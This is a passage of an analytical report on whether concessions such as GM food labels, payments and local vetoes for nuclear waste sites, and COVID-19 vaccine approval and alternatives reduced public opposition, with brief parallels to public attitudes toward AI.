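The 19% figure appears to be 0.594 divided by 3.077, the level of opposition that the model predicted for Vermont after labelling. Dividing by the predicted level without labels gives 16%. Both percentages describe a change in an average score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

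The averages for each survey raise a bigger doubt.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels required from July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Opposition in Vermont jumped a few months before the labels arrived, fell sharply afterwards, and by March 2017 had returned to about where it was in 2014. If we leave out March 2016, the simple estimate of the labels' effect shrinks from 0.28 to about 0.15 points. The larger estimate of 0.59 probably comes from assuming that opposition would have kept rising without labels, and three surveys before the law are too few to tell whether it would have.

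Campaigning could explain the jump. Kolodinsky and Lusk wrote that Vermont had no campaigns to sway voters, because the legislature passed the law without a public vote. But economists who interviewed the leaders of Vermont Right to Know, the coalition behind the law, learned that it ran a series of local campaigns after the law passed. The state also asked the public for comments on the details. If this activity raised opposition and then ended, opposition would have fallen in late 2016 with or without the labels.

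The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while everyone else said how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes a fixed difference between the questions, but someone who objects to corporate control could become less opposed without becoming less worried about health.

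Even if the labels did lower opposition, the reason is unclear. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give people a sense of control, which would make the fall a direct response to the objection about choice. Lusk also suggested, in a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust may decide that if the company is comfortable with the ingredients, they are too. Popular Science's *Labeling GMOs might not actually make them seem scarier* suggests that residents may have felt less strongly once GM food seemed easier to avoid, in which case they still dislike it but no longer need to fight it. The surveys don't compare people who had complained about lack of choice with people who had other objections, a comparison that would have helped to separate these explanations.

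### Did shoppers treat the label as a warning?

Sales data provide a partial check on the surveys. *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022) compares supermarkets in Vermont with supermarkets in Oregon and Washington. In the month when Vermont's labelling law was in force, sales of labelled soups fell by 5.9% there, while sales of products labelled non-GMO rose by 2.5% and sales of organic products by 1.7%. Some shoppers seemed at first to treat the label as a warning. The non-GMO and organic gains later disappeared, and by the end of 2017 sales of the soups had risen by 6%.

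According to Grow's *The Food Label Effect*, the soup maker had put the same labels on its cans nationwide months earlier. Shoppers in all three states had the same information, so the fall in Vermont probably came from the attention the law attracted. The later rise might reflect warmer attitudes, as the economists suggest, but it concerns one company's soups, and other things could have changed in Vermont over those 17 months.

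Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, who also interviewed the campaigners, studied breakfast cereals in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021). They compared Vermont with the counties in Maine whose cereal sales had followed the most similar pattern. After the labelling bill passed Vermont's House of Representatives in May 2013, the non-GMO share of cereal sales rose 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the comparison counties. They found no further change when the labels became compulsory three years later. Their estimate for GM cereals was uncertain by about 4 points either way, so they could have missed a small or brief reaction like the one to soup.

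The debate over labelling seems to have influenced shoppers more than the labels did. The published version of the study, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (2023), attributes 36% of the take-up of new non-GMO products to differences in public awareness caused by legislative activity. Sales of these products rose even in states where no labelling law took effect. People who wanted to avoid GM food could already look for a non-GMO label, so a compulsory GM label gave them little new information.

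Demand for labels was also weaker than polls implied. Adalja and colleagues cite a 2016 poll in which 88% of consumers wanted GM labels. But voters had narrowly rejected compulsory labelling in Washington in 2013, and had rejected it in Oregon and Colorado in 2014. Food companies spent millions of dollars opposing such laws, and voters had to consider costs and counterarguments that few poll questions mention.

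### The national disclosure rule

Since January 2022, US companies have had to disclose GM ingredients under a national rule that uses the unfamiliar word "bioengineered". Nobody can repeat the Vermont comparison, because the national rule applied to every state at once. IPM Newsroom's *GMO food labeling has been required in the U.S. for a year* reported that it was hard to say whether shoppers had noticed. In the same article, Brian Ronholm of the consumer organisation Consumer Reports complained that the rule required only small print or a small symbol.

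The rule also left out much of what people had asked for. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) that many highly refined foods were exempt from disclosure because no modified genetic material was detectable in them. Companies could also disclose through a QR code, which shoppers must scan with a phone. A federal appeals court rejected both provisions in October 2025. Inklebarger (2026) reports in *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* that a court has since ordered the Department of Agriculture to rewrite the rule by 1 January 2028. Until then, a lack of change in public opinion would be weak evidence about the effect of labelling, because so many GM foods carry no visible label.

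Caputo, Kilders and Lusk, in *The effect of the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*, tested forms of disclosure in a choice experiment with 2,004 US consumers. Participants chose among conventional, organic, non-GMO, bioengineered and gene-edited lettuce at varying prices, or could buy none. They generally preferred the conventional, organic and non-GMO lettuce. They liked the official "bioengineered" symbol best of the forms of disclosure. When the symbol appeared, people who had chosen to read more about the production methods sometimes valued the bioengineered lettuce above the conventional one.

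That is evidence against the idea that a label works as a warning. But people who seek out information probably differ from those who don't, and every version of the experiment disclosed the modification in some way, so it can't show how a label compares with no disclosure. The choices were also hypothetical.

Asking people whether labels affect them is no substitute for such experiments. *Perceptions of genetically modified and bioengineered organisms and corresponding food labels* reports that most students at Binghamton University in New York said neither non-GMO nor bioengineered labels influenced what they bought, but most picked products with the non-GMO label when they had to choose. In contrast, *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found no effect of labels on students' choices, although the students disliked GM food.

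### What people say and what they buy

GM food could also win people over by being cheaper or better. In *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) asked a demographically representative sample of 97 French consumers to bid for food products that differed only in their GM content. The bids indicated that 35% would not buy the GM product at all, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% either didn't care or valued it more. The margin of error on the 35% is about 10 points, but even 45% is far below the overwhelming opposition that French surveys recorded at the time.

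Noussair told the trade news site Just Food that "opinion surveys capture the respondent in the role of a voter". Someone may want the government to ban GM crops and still buy a cheap GM biscuit, since one purchase won't affect whether farmers grow them. The bids show that opposition to the technology predicts purchases badly, and that a discount can sell a product without persuading the buyer that it should exist. They don't prove that people exaggerated their opposition to pollsters.

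ISAAA's *Acceptance of GM Food* (2007), from an organisation that promotes GM crops, describes how Knight and his co-authors at the University of Otago in New Zealand sold fruit at roadside stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, Belgium, France, Germany and the UK. The stalls offered organic, conventional and "spray-free genetically modified" fruit, and the researchers varied the prices. Sellers told customers who asked that the GM fruit contained genes that let it make its own natural insecticide. All the fruit was the same local, non-GM produce, according to The Fish Site, so differences in taste or appearance could not affect the choice. The researchers also gave people a paper survey with photographs of the fruit and the same decision to make, and the answers differed from what customers did at the stalls.

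Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* concludes that Europeans may accept GM food much more readily than people had assumed if it offers them a clear benefit. In an earlier purchasing experiment by Knight, Mather and Holdsworth (2005), about 30% of customers were willing to buy GM cherries that were either cheaper or spray-free. That is close to the 36% of Europeans who told a Eurobarometer survey that they would definitely or probably buy GM food if it cost less than other food. People seem to predict their response to a discount fairly well when a survey asks about one, but we can't say the same of most questions about what would change people's attitudes.

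Neither a lower price nor the absence of pesticide spray addresses the complaint that GM food is unnatural or that corporations control it. Spray-free fruit may reassure people about one health risk, but not the one they associate with GM. People responded to something that a list of their objections would not have suggested, as they did when a manufacturer halved its prices in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues. About 70% of customers at the fruit stalls in the 2005 experiment still did not buy GM cherries, though some of them may just have preferred the other fruit.

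### Who owns the crop

Golden Rice tested the objection to corporate control. Two university researchers invented the rice, which is modified to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. The International Rice Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in the Philippines, developed it for poor farmers, who would pay no licence fee. Greenpeace still campaigned against it, and in 2013 protesters tore up a field trial. Opponents argued that the rice would open the way for commercial GM crops, so taking the profit out of one product didn't stop them associating it with the industry.

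Campaigners are a small, committed group, and the wider public may feel differently. A better test would describe the same crop to everyone and randomly vary whether a company, a university or a charity developed it. If stated reasons predict which concessions work, having a charity develop the crop should reduce opposition more among people who had earlier complained about corporations than among those who had complained about safety.

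### A national debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government responded to complaints that the public had not been consulted about GM crops by holding a debate called *GM Nation?*. An independent steering board oversaw the debate, which included several hundred local meetings and produced about 37,000 feedback forms. Most of the forms expressed opposition to GM crops, but people who attend meetings on a controversial subject tend to have strong views.

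The organisers expected this, so they also recruited 77 members of the public with no previous involvement and brought them together twice, two weeks apart, with time in between to look into the subject themselves. The participants became more willing to accept that GM crops might have medical benefits or help poor countries, but their worries about the risks hardened. The steering board also found widespread mistrust of the government and of multinational companies.

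The *GM Nation?* public debate did not reassure people. However, it was a weaker concession than it sounded, because the government kept the decision for itself. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, and within weeks the company that owned it gave up on growing it in Britain. Nobody measured whether participants were more willing than others to accept the decision, so the debate doesn't show whether consultation makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept.

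*Willingness to Pay for Enhanced Mandatory Labelling of Genetically Modified Soybean Oil* describes a smaller consultation on genetically engineered salmon in British Columbia, Canada. Participants likewise ended up making more demands, calling for compulsory labels as a minimum. They strongly distrusted the existing oversight, and biotechnology companies' apparent reluctance to label their products increased that distrust.

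### Gene-edited plants in Europe

The EU has since decided to withdraw one of its concessions for some plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted new rules for gene-edited crops, which, according to *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, will apply from 17 July 2028. EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) sets out the two categories:

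| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few, and of a kind that conventional breeding could produce | More extensive or complex |
| Risk assessment and authorisation | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | Yes |
| Label on food | No | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes |
| Countries may ban cultivation | No | Yes |

The law answers some objections but not others. Treating category 1 plants as conventional may ease the objection that they are unnatural, if people accept that an edit is natural when breeding could have produced it. Parliament also kept plants that tolerate weedkiller or make insecticide out of this category. The law partly addresses corporate control by barring patents on traits that occur in nature and preserving farmers' right to save and replant seed. But shoppers will not be able to tell which foods come from category 1 plants. According to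 *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops*, Parliament's environment committee gave up its demand for food labels in January 2026 and accepted labels on seed, which let farmers and food companies keep their supply free of gene-edited plants. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

Most Europeans who had heard of the new techniques wanted labels on the food, according to a 2021 Ipsos poll for the Green group in the European Parliament. The Greens opposed relaxing the rules, and the US record suggests that demand for labels can shrink when people have to weigh it against costs. Still, the decision offers a way to test whether lack of choice drives opposition. If it does, unlabelled gene-edited food should meet more resistance than labelled food once it reaches the shops, even though category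 1 plants differ less from conventional ones. Surveys would need to start before 2028 so that researchers don't have to guess at earlier opinion, as they did with Vermont.

### From food to AI

Of the findings on GM food, the gap between people's opinions as voters and their choices as consumers applies most easily to AI. Millions of people who tell pollsters that AI is bad for society use a chatbot because it is free and useful, just as French opponents of GM food would buy it at a discount. Growing use of AI is therefore poor evidence that opposition is fading. The sales in Vermont suggest that a long public argument about an AI law may raise opposition before the law can reduce it. Comparing surveys taken just before and just after the law could then overstate how much it reassured people.

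Labels carry over less well to AI. Shoppers can avoid a labelled food by buying another, but a notice that an employer screens applicants with AI offers no such choice to someone who needs the job. Disclosure would have to come with a right to refuse, such as the option of human evaluation, which job seekers valued in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. Refusing also protects people only from harms that come with using the product. It doesn't stop GM maize from being grown near their homes or translators from losing clients to chatbots.

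## Did payment, safety and a local veto reduce opposition to nuclear sites?

People who live near a nuclear plant or a radioactive waste store can't avoid it by buying from another company. Governments and nuclear companies have offered these communities money, better safety and, in some countries, the right to refuse a site. Much of the evidence concerns *repositories*, the underground facilities where countries plan to bury their nuclear waste.

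### An offer of money in a Swiss village

In 1993 Swiss planners were considering a nuclear waste repository under the Wellenberg, a mountain near the village of Wolfenschiessen. That spring the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of the area for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Frey and Jegen report in *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000) that 50.8% of respondents would permit a repository in their community, 44.9% were opposed and 4.3% did not care where it went.

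The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the host community. They offered 117 people CHF 2,500 a year each, 102 people CHF 5,000 and 86 people CHF 7,500. The median household earned CHF 5,250 a month, so the highest offer would have given a couple nearly three months' extra income every year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, so at least half of the people who had agreed to a repository without payment refused it with payment.

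The size of the offer made no significant difference, although the groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real gap of ten points between the lowest and highest offers. When the economists raised the offer to people who had refused, only one person accepted. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post on the research.

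The survey had no group that heard the question twice without an offer of money, so some people may have changed their answer because the interviewer asked again. Others may have refused in the hope of a better offer, but if so, more of them should have accepted the higher one.

The village later voted on a real offer. In May 1994 the national waste agency, Nagra, signed an agreement with Wolfenschiessen and its canton, Nidwalden. Année Politique Suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs* gives the terms as CHF 3.5 million a year for 40 years, plus free electricity for the canton. The payment was roughly CHF 1,750 a year for each of the village's 2,000 or so residents. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% of the village's voters agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository.

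Support was higher in the real vote than in either round of the survey. We don't know how the village would have voted without the money, and people who vote may differ from people who answer surveys. The difference between the offers could also matter, because the village had negotiated the real payment, which would go to the community, while the survey described a payment to individuals that parliament had already settled.

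The repository also needed a mining concession from the canton, but 52.5% of cantonal voters rejected it on 25 June 1995. In 2002 the developers requested a test tunnel instead of a full repository. This smaller project was supposed to have a better chance, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that 57.5% of cantonal voters opposed it, while Wolfenschiessen again voted in favour.

### Crowding out, or a warning of danger?

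Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed their survey result to *crowding out*, a fall in willingness to accept something because payment was offered for it. Many residents may have felt that someone had to take the country's waste and that accepting it was their duty as citizens. An offer of money could lead them to see it as a business deal instead, and those who disliked living near a repository could see it as a bad deal.

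Frey and Jegen describe the effect with a simple model. Let P be how much a person does for some cause and E be the size of the outside incentive. The person gets benefits B from acting, including the satisfaction of doing the right thing, and bears costs C. They do more until one further step would cost as much as it is worth. The effect of a larger incentive is then:

change in P for each unit of E = (B_PE − C_PE) ÷ (C_PP − B_PP)

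B_PE is how much the incentive changes the benefit of each further step, and C_PE is how much it changes the cost. The bottom of the fraction is always positive, because each further step brings less benefit and costs more than the one before. Suppose a payment lowers the cost of a step by 2 and lowers its benefit by 5. The top of the fraction is −5 − (−2) = −3, so the person does less. If the payment left the benefit unchanged, the top would be 0 − (−2) = 2 and the person would do more, as ordinary economics predicts.

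In this theory, payment reduces people's own motivation when they feel it controls them or fails to acknowledge their goodwill. A payment that feels supportive can strengthen that motivation. Swissnuclear, the industry body, seems to have learned this lesson. Its *Settlements and compensation* describes the payments planned for a future repository as recognition of a contribution to society, with the amount to be negotiated.

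Another explanation is that residents may take parliament's offer of thousands of francs a year as a warning that the repository is more dangerous than they had thought. *Informative inducement* describes three experiments on taking part in research studies that carried some risk. When a study offered more money, people thought it was riskier and spent longer reading about the risks. But they were also more willing to take part, so the warning did not outweigh the attraction of the money.

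Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents directly whether they took a high payment as a sign of danger, and few said they did. That is weak evidence against a warning effect, because people are often unaware of what has influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson found. A better check would be to ask people, before and after the offer, how dangerous they think the repository is. If payment acts as a warning, their estimates should rise. If it weakens their sense of duty instead, their estimates should stay the same, and acceptance should fall most among people who had called accepting the repository a duty.

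Evidence of crowding out elsewhere is mixed. A developer in Pennsylvania offered townships jobs, cash and guarantees on house prices for hosting radioactive waste, but none volunteered. Oberholzer-Gee and Howard Kunreuther asked 509 township supervisors how they would vote in a referendum and how they would react to three times as much cash. Frey and Jegen report that the larger offer lowered the supervisors' willingness to support the project by 11 percentage points, but only after the researchers adjusted for the extra public support the supervisors expected the money to bring, so the larger offer could have raised support overall.

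Crowding out also requires some initial goodwill. Residents who already oppose a site have little, so payment might not change their opposition. This matters for data centres because developers would mostly be paying people who already object.

### Money and sacred values

Payment can make opponents more hostile when they regard the issue as sacred. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed the compromise they considered, such as giving up land or the right of refugees to return. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also rejected any trade-off for peace, however great the benefit to their people. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees. Surveys have identified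 absolute opponents of AI and GM food in much the same way.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three hypothetical peace deals. The basic deal required a painful compromise, such as giving up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year from Israel to each Palestinian family for ten years. The third instead added a symbolic sacrifice by the other side, such as Israel formally declaring that it was giving up what it saw as its sacred right to the West Bank.

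The material benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, but it increased anger and support for violent resistance among absolutists. The symbolic sacrifice reduced both among absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by about three-quarters. It did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably responding to the gesture itself.

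Earlier laboratory studies suggested that people give up supposedly sacred values if offered enough in return. Those studies mostly involved North American students and unrealistic scenarios, while Ginges and colleagues asked people about their own homes and country. But the deals they proposed were still hypothetical, and few people feel as strongly about a waste site or a chatbot as these participants did about Jerusalem. In AI, the closest parallel to a symbolic sacrifice might be a company apologizing to artists for using their work without asking. No experiment has tested whether such an apology would reduce artists' opposition.

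In the Swiss survey, the offer of payment put off Wolfenschiessen residents who had been willing to accept the repository, whereas in the Middle East such offers hardened the views of people who already opposed the compromise. An official who knows only that payment "can backfire" might therefore worry about the wrong group.

### Are people afraid of the risk or of nuclear power?

The nuclear industry has mostly responded to public fear by designing safer reactors. These reduce the *actuarial risk*, which is the harm experts expect given how likely each accident is. Abdulla (2018) argues that the public's *dread* of nuclear power is different, because people see its risks as involuntary, unknown, uncontrollable and catastrophic. A lower accident rate doesn't necessarily change that perception.

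To separate the two, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, asked 1,226 Americans to build a mix of electricity sources that would halve carbon emissions. Everyone saw the same information about nuclear power's risks, including the chance of a catastrophe, but only some people saw the names of the technologies. Those who saw the names chose about 40% less nuclear power than those who did not. Abdulla and colleagues estimated that building as much nuclear power as people chose without the names would take more than 40 new plants, on top of the 99 that the US had at the time.

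The name should have made no difference if people disliked nuclear power only because of the risks in the description, so the gap estimates how much opposition would remain if they fully accepted the experts' figures. Someone who says "it's too dangerous" may be sincere, but a safer reactor would address only part of their reason for objecting.

The estimate probably includes more than dread, because people also associate the name with things the risk figures don't cover, such as nuclear weapons, construction costs and waste. People may also have believed the risk figures for an unnamed technology but doubted the same figures once they knew it was nuclear, in which case distrust of the experts would account for some of the gap. The experiment changed the name and not the risk, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a safer reactor.

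Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) reports that researchers concluded the industry needs to engage better with the public as well as improve its reactors. Axios replied that high costs were a much bigger obstacle to new plants than public fear. Better communication might also do little to change the belief that nuclear risks are involuntary and uncontrollable. A local veto gives a community some control over whether a plant is built, so it might reduce dread that safer engineering does not.

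### Yucca Mountain

The United States tried to build a nuclear waste repository without the consent of the state that would host it. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. It offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada refused, and its governor vetoed the site in 2002. Congress overrode the veto that July. The Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010, and the site has never received any waste.

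Payment had little effect on the public either. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people across the country. Annual payments did not significantly reduce Nevadans' opposition to a local repository. Their willingness to accept one depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely. This is consistent with payment crowding out goodwill, because Congress had left little goodwill in Nevada to crowd out.

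*Stigma Happens* reports that the nuclear industry also spent millions of dollars trying, without success, to persuade Nevadans that the risks were small. To believe the campaign, they had to trust an industry that was trying to send them its waste.

Nevadans disagreed about Yucca Mountain. Officials in Nye County, which contains the site and had the most to gain from the jobs, supported continuing with the project. In Switzerland, too, the village wanted the repository and the canton around it did not. Whether a project has local consent can therefore depend on how large an area counts as local.

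### Places that could refuse

In *consent-based siting*, a developer looks for a community willing to host a facility and lets that community withdraw. In 2012 a US government commission recommended this approach after the failure at Yucca Mountain. *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting* (2013) describes four studies that the Department of Energy then used to learn from past attempts. Finland, Sweden and Canada had already given communities a say, and several of those communities refused.

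| Place | Decision | What the developer offered |
|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | 71% against in a referendum (1995) | Further study of the area |
| Malå, Sweden | 54% against in a referendum (1997) | Further study of the area |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Council voted 20–7 in favour (2000) | A loan for a new home for the elderly and rent for a manor house |
| Saugeen Ojibway Nation, Canada | 1,058 votes against, 170 in favour (2020) | C$150 million |
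| Östhammar, Sweden | Council voted 38–7 in favour (2020) | A quarter of a fund of up to SEK 2 billion |
| Ignace, Canada | 77% in favour in a community vote (2024) | C$170 million over 80 years |
| South Bruce, Canada | 51% in favour in a referendum (2024) | C$418 million over 138 years |

Finland's parliament approved the Eurajoki site by 159 votes to 3 in 2001. In Sweden, the waste company SKB finished investigating two willing municipalities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, in 2007 and chose Östhammar in 2009. In November 2024 Canada chose a site near Ignace after both Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site, voted to proceed. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation had rejected a repository for less radioactive waste beside Canada's largest nuclear plant.

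The willing communities were also offered money, so such offers do not always reduce acceptance. The Swedish terms were unusual because three-quarters of the fund was to go to Oskarshamn, the municipality that would not get the repository, which makes the money hard to see as a bribe. In Canada, the money was part of a contract that local people could read and vote on. Payment may be less likely to offend people who are free to turn it down, although these cases also differ from Nevada in many other ways.

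These votes are weaker evidence that a veto lowers opposition. If a country asks many communities and builds only where people agree, it will end up with a willing host even if nobody changes their mind. The Swedish company dropped Storuman and Malå, where opposition was strong, and went elsewhere. To show that a veto reduces opposition, researchers would have to compare opinion in the same place with and without one. Eurajoki's council did drop its opposition to a repository in the 1990s, which may be a sign that a veto helps. But by then Finland had also banned the export of nuclear waste, and the local plant would keep producing waste whatever the council decided.

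### Did the willing hosts already have nuclear industry?

Eurajoki, Östhammar and Oskarshamn all had nuclear power plants, and South Bruce is close to one. People there knew the industry, and many depended on it for work. Used fuel was already sitting at the Finnish and Swedish plants, so a deep repository could make their surroundings safer. Residents of Wolfenschiessen or Nevada had no such reason to want one. The first four communities might therefore have agreed even without a veto.

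The refusals support this objection, since neither Storuman nor Malå had a nuclear plant. Finland considered four places in detail, and polls found majorities in favour in the two that had nuclear plants but not in the other two.

Ignace is the best counterexample. This small town in north-western Ontario is far from any nuclear plant, and it lost jobs when the local mines closed. Its need for income could explain its yes vote as well as its right to refuse does. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, by contrast, had lived beside a huge nuclear plant for decades and voted no by about six to one. Many members felt that nobody had asked them before building the plant, so experience of the industry can also be a reason to refuse. Nevada had likewise hosted nuclear weapons tests for decades.

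An existing nuclear industry therefore makes agreement more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A formal veto isn't enough to win people over either. A review for the UK government recommends that residents have a visible effect on the plans, because consultations in which the developer does all the talking don't build trust. By that standard, the veto Congress gave Nevada was only nominal.

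Switzerland took away the cantons' veto after Nidwalden used it twice. The head of Nagra, the nuclear waste agency, had called for this in 2002 because a canton with only 28,000 eligible voters could decide for the whole country, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss fail to find a place for nuclear waste*. Nagra has since chosen a site in the canton of Zurich. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, a 2023 survey for Nagra, found that most Swiss people accepted the proposal and that 84% thought it fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland. But 24% said the subject did not interest them as long as the repository was not in their neighbourhood. These national figures do not measure acceptance among people who live near the site.

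### Twenty-five years of opinion on local plants

Gallup (2026) has asked Americans six times whether they would favour or oppose a nuclear plant in their area.

| Year | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 63% | 44% |
| 2004 | 37% | 59% | 37% |
| 2005 | 35% | 63% | 44% |
| 2006 | 42% | 55% | 37% |
| 2007 | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| 2026 | 45% | 53% | 34% |

Opposition was lower in 2026 than in any earlier survey, but only six points lower than in 2007. That decline is modest, given that opposition fell by eight points between 2005 and 2006 alone and then rose again. The 2006 figures came from only 498 people, which may explain some of the movement. Gallup didn't ask the question between 2007 and 2026, so the series can't show how the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan affected local opposition, or how quickly any effect faded.

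Support for nuclear power in general has risen more than support for a local plant. Gallup (2006) found that general support rose from 46% in 2001 to 56% in 2004, while support for a local plant rose by three points. General support reached a high of 62% in Gallup's 2010 poll, and it rose from 55% in 2023 to 61% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that the share who wanted more plants rose from 43% to about six in ten.

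This recent rise is hard to credit to any concession. The industry had been promoting safer reactors for years before the rise began, and no national offer of payments or local vetoes came at a time that could explain it. Concern about energy supplies and climate change is a more likely cause, and technology companies have also said they want nuclear power for their data centres. These developments made the electricity seem more useful without making any plant safer or giving its neighbours more control.

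Some people who support nuclear energy do not want a plant nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 71% of people who wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy would favour a plant in their area, so nearly three in ten would not. Some of them may be waiting for better terms, while others may want the electricity but hope that a town like Eurajoki or Ignace will agree to host the plant.

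## Did removing stated objections to vaccines raise uptake?

Health authorities record vaccinations, so we can compare the reasons people gave for refusing a vaccine with what they did after those reasons were addressed. COVID-19 vaccines are especially useful for this because pollsters repeatedly asked unvaccinated people what was stopping them, and governments then removed several of the obstacles. Vaccination records don't show whether people changed their minds, though, because someone may get vaccinated to keep a job and still oppose the vaccine.

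### Full approval

US regulators first allowed COVID-19 vaccines under an emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval. In a June 2021 survey by KFF (2021), a US health research organisation, 31% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. About half of those who wanted to "wait and see" said the same.

This was a change question, and KFF doubted the answers, suggesting that many respondents were expressing a general worry about safety. Only a third of all adults knew that the vaccines lacked full approval. Among unvaccinated people, those who knew were hardly more likely than the rest to say that approval would sway them (32% compared with 31%). If the lack of approval had been holding people back, it should have mattered most to those who knew about it.

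The Food and Drug Administration fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, projected how many doses Americans would have taken without the approval, based on the previous 30 days and the trend in the UK. They stopped counting on 8 September, the day before President Biden announced new vaccine mandates.

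| Doses after approval | Projected without approval | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 7.4 million | 6.2 million | −16% |
| Doses completing a course | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | +77% |

About 90 million adults were unvaccinated at the time of KFF's survey, so 31% of them would be roughly 28 million people. Far fewer than that got a first dose in the 17 days after approval. But the shortfall in first doses against the projection doesn't show that approval discouraged people. First doses had been climbing as the Delta variant spread, and a projection based on that rise would be too high if the rise faded.

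The rise in second doses is also weaker evidence that approval changed people's minds. Second doses were due three or four weeks after the first, so many people who got theirs in late August had started during the Delta surge. Approval may have reassured some who were hesitating between doses, but they had already accepted a first dose.

Approval could also have raised uptake by making mandates easier to impose. The Pentagon ordered troops to get vaccinated the day after the FDA's decision. In a September KFF survey of newly vaccinated people, 35% cited requirements for activities such as travel as a reason, 19% cited an employer's mandate and 15% cited full approval (The Washington Times, 2021). The Delta surge was the main reason. Some of the 15% would probably have gotten vaccinated anyway and cited approval because it sounded respectable.

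Puerto Rico's experience suggests that mandates raised uptake more than approval did. Daily vaccinations there had slowed after half of the eligible population had a first dose, but *Effectiveness estimates of three COVID-19 vaccines based on observational data* reports that they rose again after several mandates in July and August 2021. By mid-October about 70% of the population had completed a course, a higher share than in any US state. Delta was spreading at the same time, so the mandates can't be credited with the whole increase.

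### A vaccine for people who objected to mRNA

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which the body's cells use to make a protein from the virus. No vaccine in general use had worked this way before, and many people said the technology was too new. The Novavax vaccine contains the protein itself, a more traditional approach, so it was almost exactly what people who objected to mRNA had asked for.

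Surveys disagreed about how many people wanted it.

| Survey | Unvaccinated or hesitant people who said they wanted such a vaccine |
|---|---|
| Germany, late 2021 | 30% would wait for a non-mRNA vaccine and then take it |
| Germany, October 2021 | 8% gave waiting for an alternative vaccine as a reason |
| US, early 2022 (400 hesitant people) | 55% would probably take a protein-based vaccine |
| US, January–February 2022 | 16% probably or definitely would |
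| US, June 2022 | 11% would |

The German figures on what would persuade people to get vaccinated come from *Totimpfstoffe, Prämien und Co*, an article on PTA IN LOVE, a site for pharmacy assistants. The figures on why people were unvaccinated come from a survey for the federal health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium). People show more interest in an offer when a pollster mentions it than when they are asked to explain why they are unvaccinated.

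The lowest US figure comes from the polling firm Morning Consult, whose *Novavax’s Traditional Vaccine for COVID-19 Could Hit the U.S. Soon* (2022) reported that 77% of unvaccinated adults wouldn't take the vaccine. That seems to combine the 57% who weren't planning to take it with the 20% who weren't sure, which *Can protein vaccines for COVID-19 win over the vaccine-hesitant?* (Hammershaimb and colleagues, 2023) lists separately.

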